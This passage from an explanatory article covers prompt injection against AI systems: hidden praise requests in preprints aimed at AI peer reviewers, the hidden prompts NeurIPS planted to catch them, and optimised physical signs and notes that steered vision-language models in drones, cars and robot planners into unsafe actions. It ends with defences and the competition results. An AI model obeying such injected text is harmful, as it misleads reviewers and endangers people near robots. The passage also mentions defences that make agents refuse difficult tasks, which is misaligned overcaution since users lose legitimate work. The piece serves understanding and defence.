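- *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested wording from the real preprints on two papers. The model already gave them average ratings of about 8 without the hidden text, so the experiment could not show that the request for praise worked. The model also ignored the request to leave out weaknesses.
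- *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) tested simple hidden text with real review data and warned of a high risk of manipulation.
- In Lin's own test, the hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

One reason for the disagreement is that a hidden request can do little to raise a score when the model already praises the paper. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) had this problem with papers that a leading AI conference had rejected, because the AI reviewers scored even the unaltered versions above the borderline for acceptance. The study suggests that the papers' authors may have improved them in response to reviewers' comments before posting them online. A hidden request therefore seems most likely to matter for a weak paper whose reviewer gives the model only a vague instruction.

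The Decoder reports that one author, a professor at KAIST in South Korea, called the practice unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of one paper. A co-author at Waseda University in Japan defended it as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". On this view, the text is meant to catch reviewers who break the rules and does not affect those who follow them.

Lin rejects this defence because the requests served the authors' interests. A genuine trap could ask for something useless to the author, such as a review of a different paper. The requests also gave the authors no obvious way to tell a manipulated review from a sincere one, since favourable reviews are common. Timothée Poisot, a biologist who had received a review evidently written by a language model, was more sympathetic to the authors, saying that reviewers who use AI were not playing fair either.

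Organisers of the 40th Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, a leading AI conference, later set a trap closer to the kind Lin describes. They added invisible instructions to submitted papers so that a model would put telltale phrases into its review, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. Critics accepted that the method catches people but said that it erodes trust. The technique is the same one that authors had used, but it benefits different people.

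### Signs that instruct robots and cars

White text hidden in a paper disappears when the paper is printed, because a printer puts no ink where the text is white. Most other ways of hiding text also work only in a digital file. An attacker who wants to instruct a machine through its camera therefore usually has to write text visible to the camera, which people can read too.

Signs bearing written instructions avoid some of the difficulties of earlier physical attacks, such as stickers on stop signs, whose computed patterns must still work after printing, at a distance and from different angles. Large letters are designed to stay legible under these conditions, and vision-language models learn to read them. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala et al., 2026) describes this as a physically delivered attack that works through language.

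The simplest attacks use text only as a false label. If someone sticks the word "sugar" on a jar of salt, a household robot or a person may fetch the wrong jar. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading labels reduced accuracy by an average of 26%. Attacks can go further by using text to tell the machine what to do.

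Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed signs to mislead drones and cars that use a vision-language model to make decisions. Their software used a set of pictures of the scene to search for effective wording, and then for the best colours, size and position. The table gives the share of cases in which the model made the attacker's chosen decision. For the first three tasks, the researchers inserted the signs into pictures they had not used in the search. For the last two, they printed the signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car.

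| Task and attacker's goal | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone lands on an unsafe roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone follows the wrong car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car takes the wrong action | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robotic car drives at an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robotic car drives at an obstacle, sign beside it | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

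The signs had a smaller effect on InternVL, an openly available model that made more mistakes even without them. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to attack because it reads text better.

GPT-4o's explanations show that it noticed the danger. In one case it noted that the robotic car might hit something if it moved forward, then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. In a simulated flight, where the drone's decisions determined where it landed, it chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs with a sign and always chose the clear roof without one.

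The appearance of a sign also affected whether an attack worked. In one test, a driving system ignored a sign held up at a crossing with pedestrians but obeyed a sign with the same word in other colours. In the drone-landing test with GPT-4o, well-chosen wording in plain black and white worked in 25.5% of cases, and optimising the colours raised this to 72.75%. Optimised colours with poorly chosen words worked in only 6.3% of cases. Success depended mainly on the message, but also on the model's sensitivity to visual details that mean nothing to a person, as in attacks with small perturbations.

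These attackers knew the system's standing instructions and could query the same model beforehand. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who did not know what the user would ask and could not query the deployed system. This attacker chose text in advance that models read reliably and put it where a model was likely to attend to it. The paper reports success rates of 70% to 98% on ten models in simulated environments, and more than 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera, under different distances, lighting and motion blur.

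Samarakoon and colleagues got lower success rates with 20 fixed, unoptimised notes. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and put a printed note in each picture. A model then had to plan how a robot arm should carry out an order such as placing a fruit in the blue basket. In 1,800 attack trials per model, the notes succeeded in 27.0% against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. A note wishing the reader a nice day never caused an error.

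The kind of note mattered more than the arrangement of the table. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that claimed to come from an operator or a safety system worked 57% to 80% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user phrased the order. Notes that changed the sorting rule worked only when the user gave a more detailed order that stated a rule, perhaps because the note then had something to replace.

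In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation. The models had read the note and treated it as a legitimate order, a different failure from mistaking a panda for a gibbon. These explanations do not prove what caused the decisions, but they fit the finding that claims of authority worked best. Qwen often did not mention the note, so the researchers warn that a more conspicuous note might work better against it.

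The experiment used still photographs, and no robot arm moved. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

The signs are perceivable and physical, like the stickers on the stop sign, but people can also understand them. A bystander might ignore graffiti on a road sign but would probably wonder about a note with orders for a robot. Burbano and colleagues found that signs in Chinese, Spanish or a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so whether people notice the attack depends partly on which languages they read.

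### Defences

A program can check for hidden text by rendering a page as an image, reading the image with text recognition, and looking for passages that software extracts from the page but that don't appear in the image. For images, Zhao and colleagues compared a model's readings of the same picture at several sizes. This check reduced the success of their attack from 61.4% to 24.3%. When attackers had one chance to adapt to the check, it reduced their success from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of the unaltered pictures in the test.

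A mismatch in these comparisons does not prove an attack, because many legitimate pages contain text that is not displayed, such as picture descriptions for blind users. The comparisons also cannot detect an instruction in plain view, such as a sign in front of a robot.

For robots, Samarakoon and colleagues tested three other defences. The table gives the success rate of their notes.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
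|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Have the model check the plan in a separate query | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Cover all text in the picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering the text blocks the attack completely because it removes the message, but it would also stop a robot from reading the label on a medicine bottle.

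A more general approach is to separate data from instructions, for example by training models to prioritise the developer's and user's words or by having one component plan the task before another reads untrusted material. Wang and colleagues argue that many tests make such defences look better than they are, because the tasks never require an agent to follow instructions in the material it reads, as it must when a user asks it to carry out the setup steps in a file. They tested eight defences, including on tasks of this kind, and found none that was secure, useful and fast at once. Some made the agent refuse difficult tasks, and some increased computation to as much as three times the normal level.

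Models themselves also differ in how well they resist injected instructions. Dziemian and colleagues describe a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the agent's task in advance and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so the organisers treat the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single injection, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

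Developers can also limit what a deceived model can do. An agent that only summarises web pages does not need access to the user's email, and without it an injected instruction can spoil the summary but cannot send a message. CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data* reports that Trail of Bits recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive actions and showing them the image as the model will receive it. Frequent confirmations annoy users, who may start to approve them without reading. Limits on actions also do not protect a peer reviewer who relies on a model's judgement, because the harm is in the text of the review.
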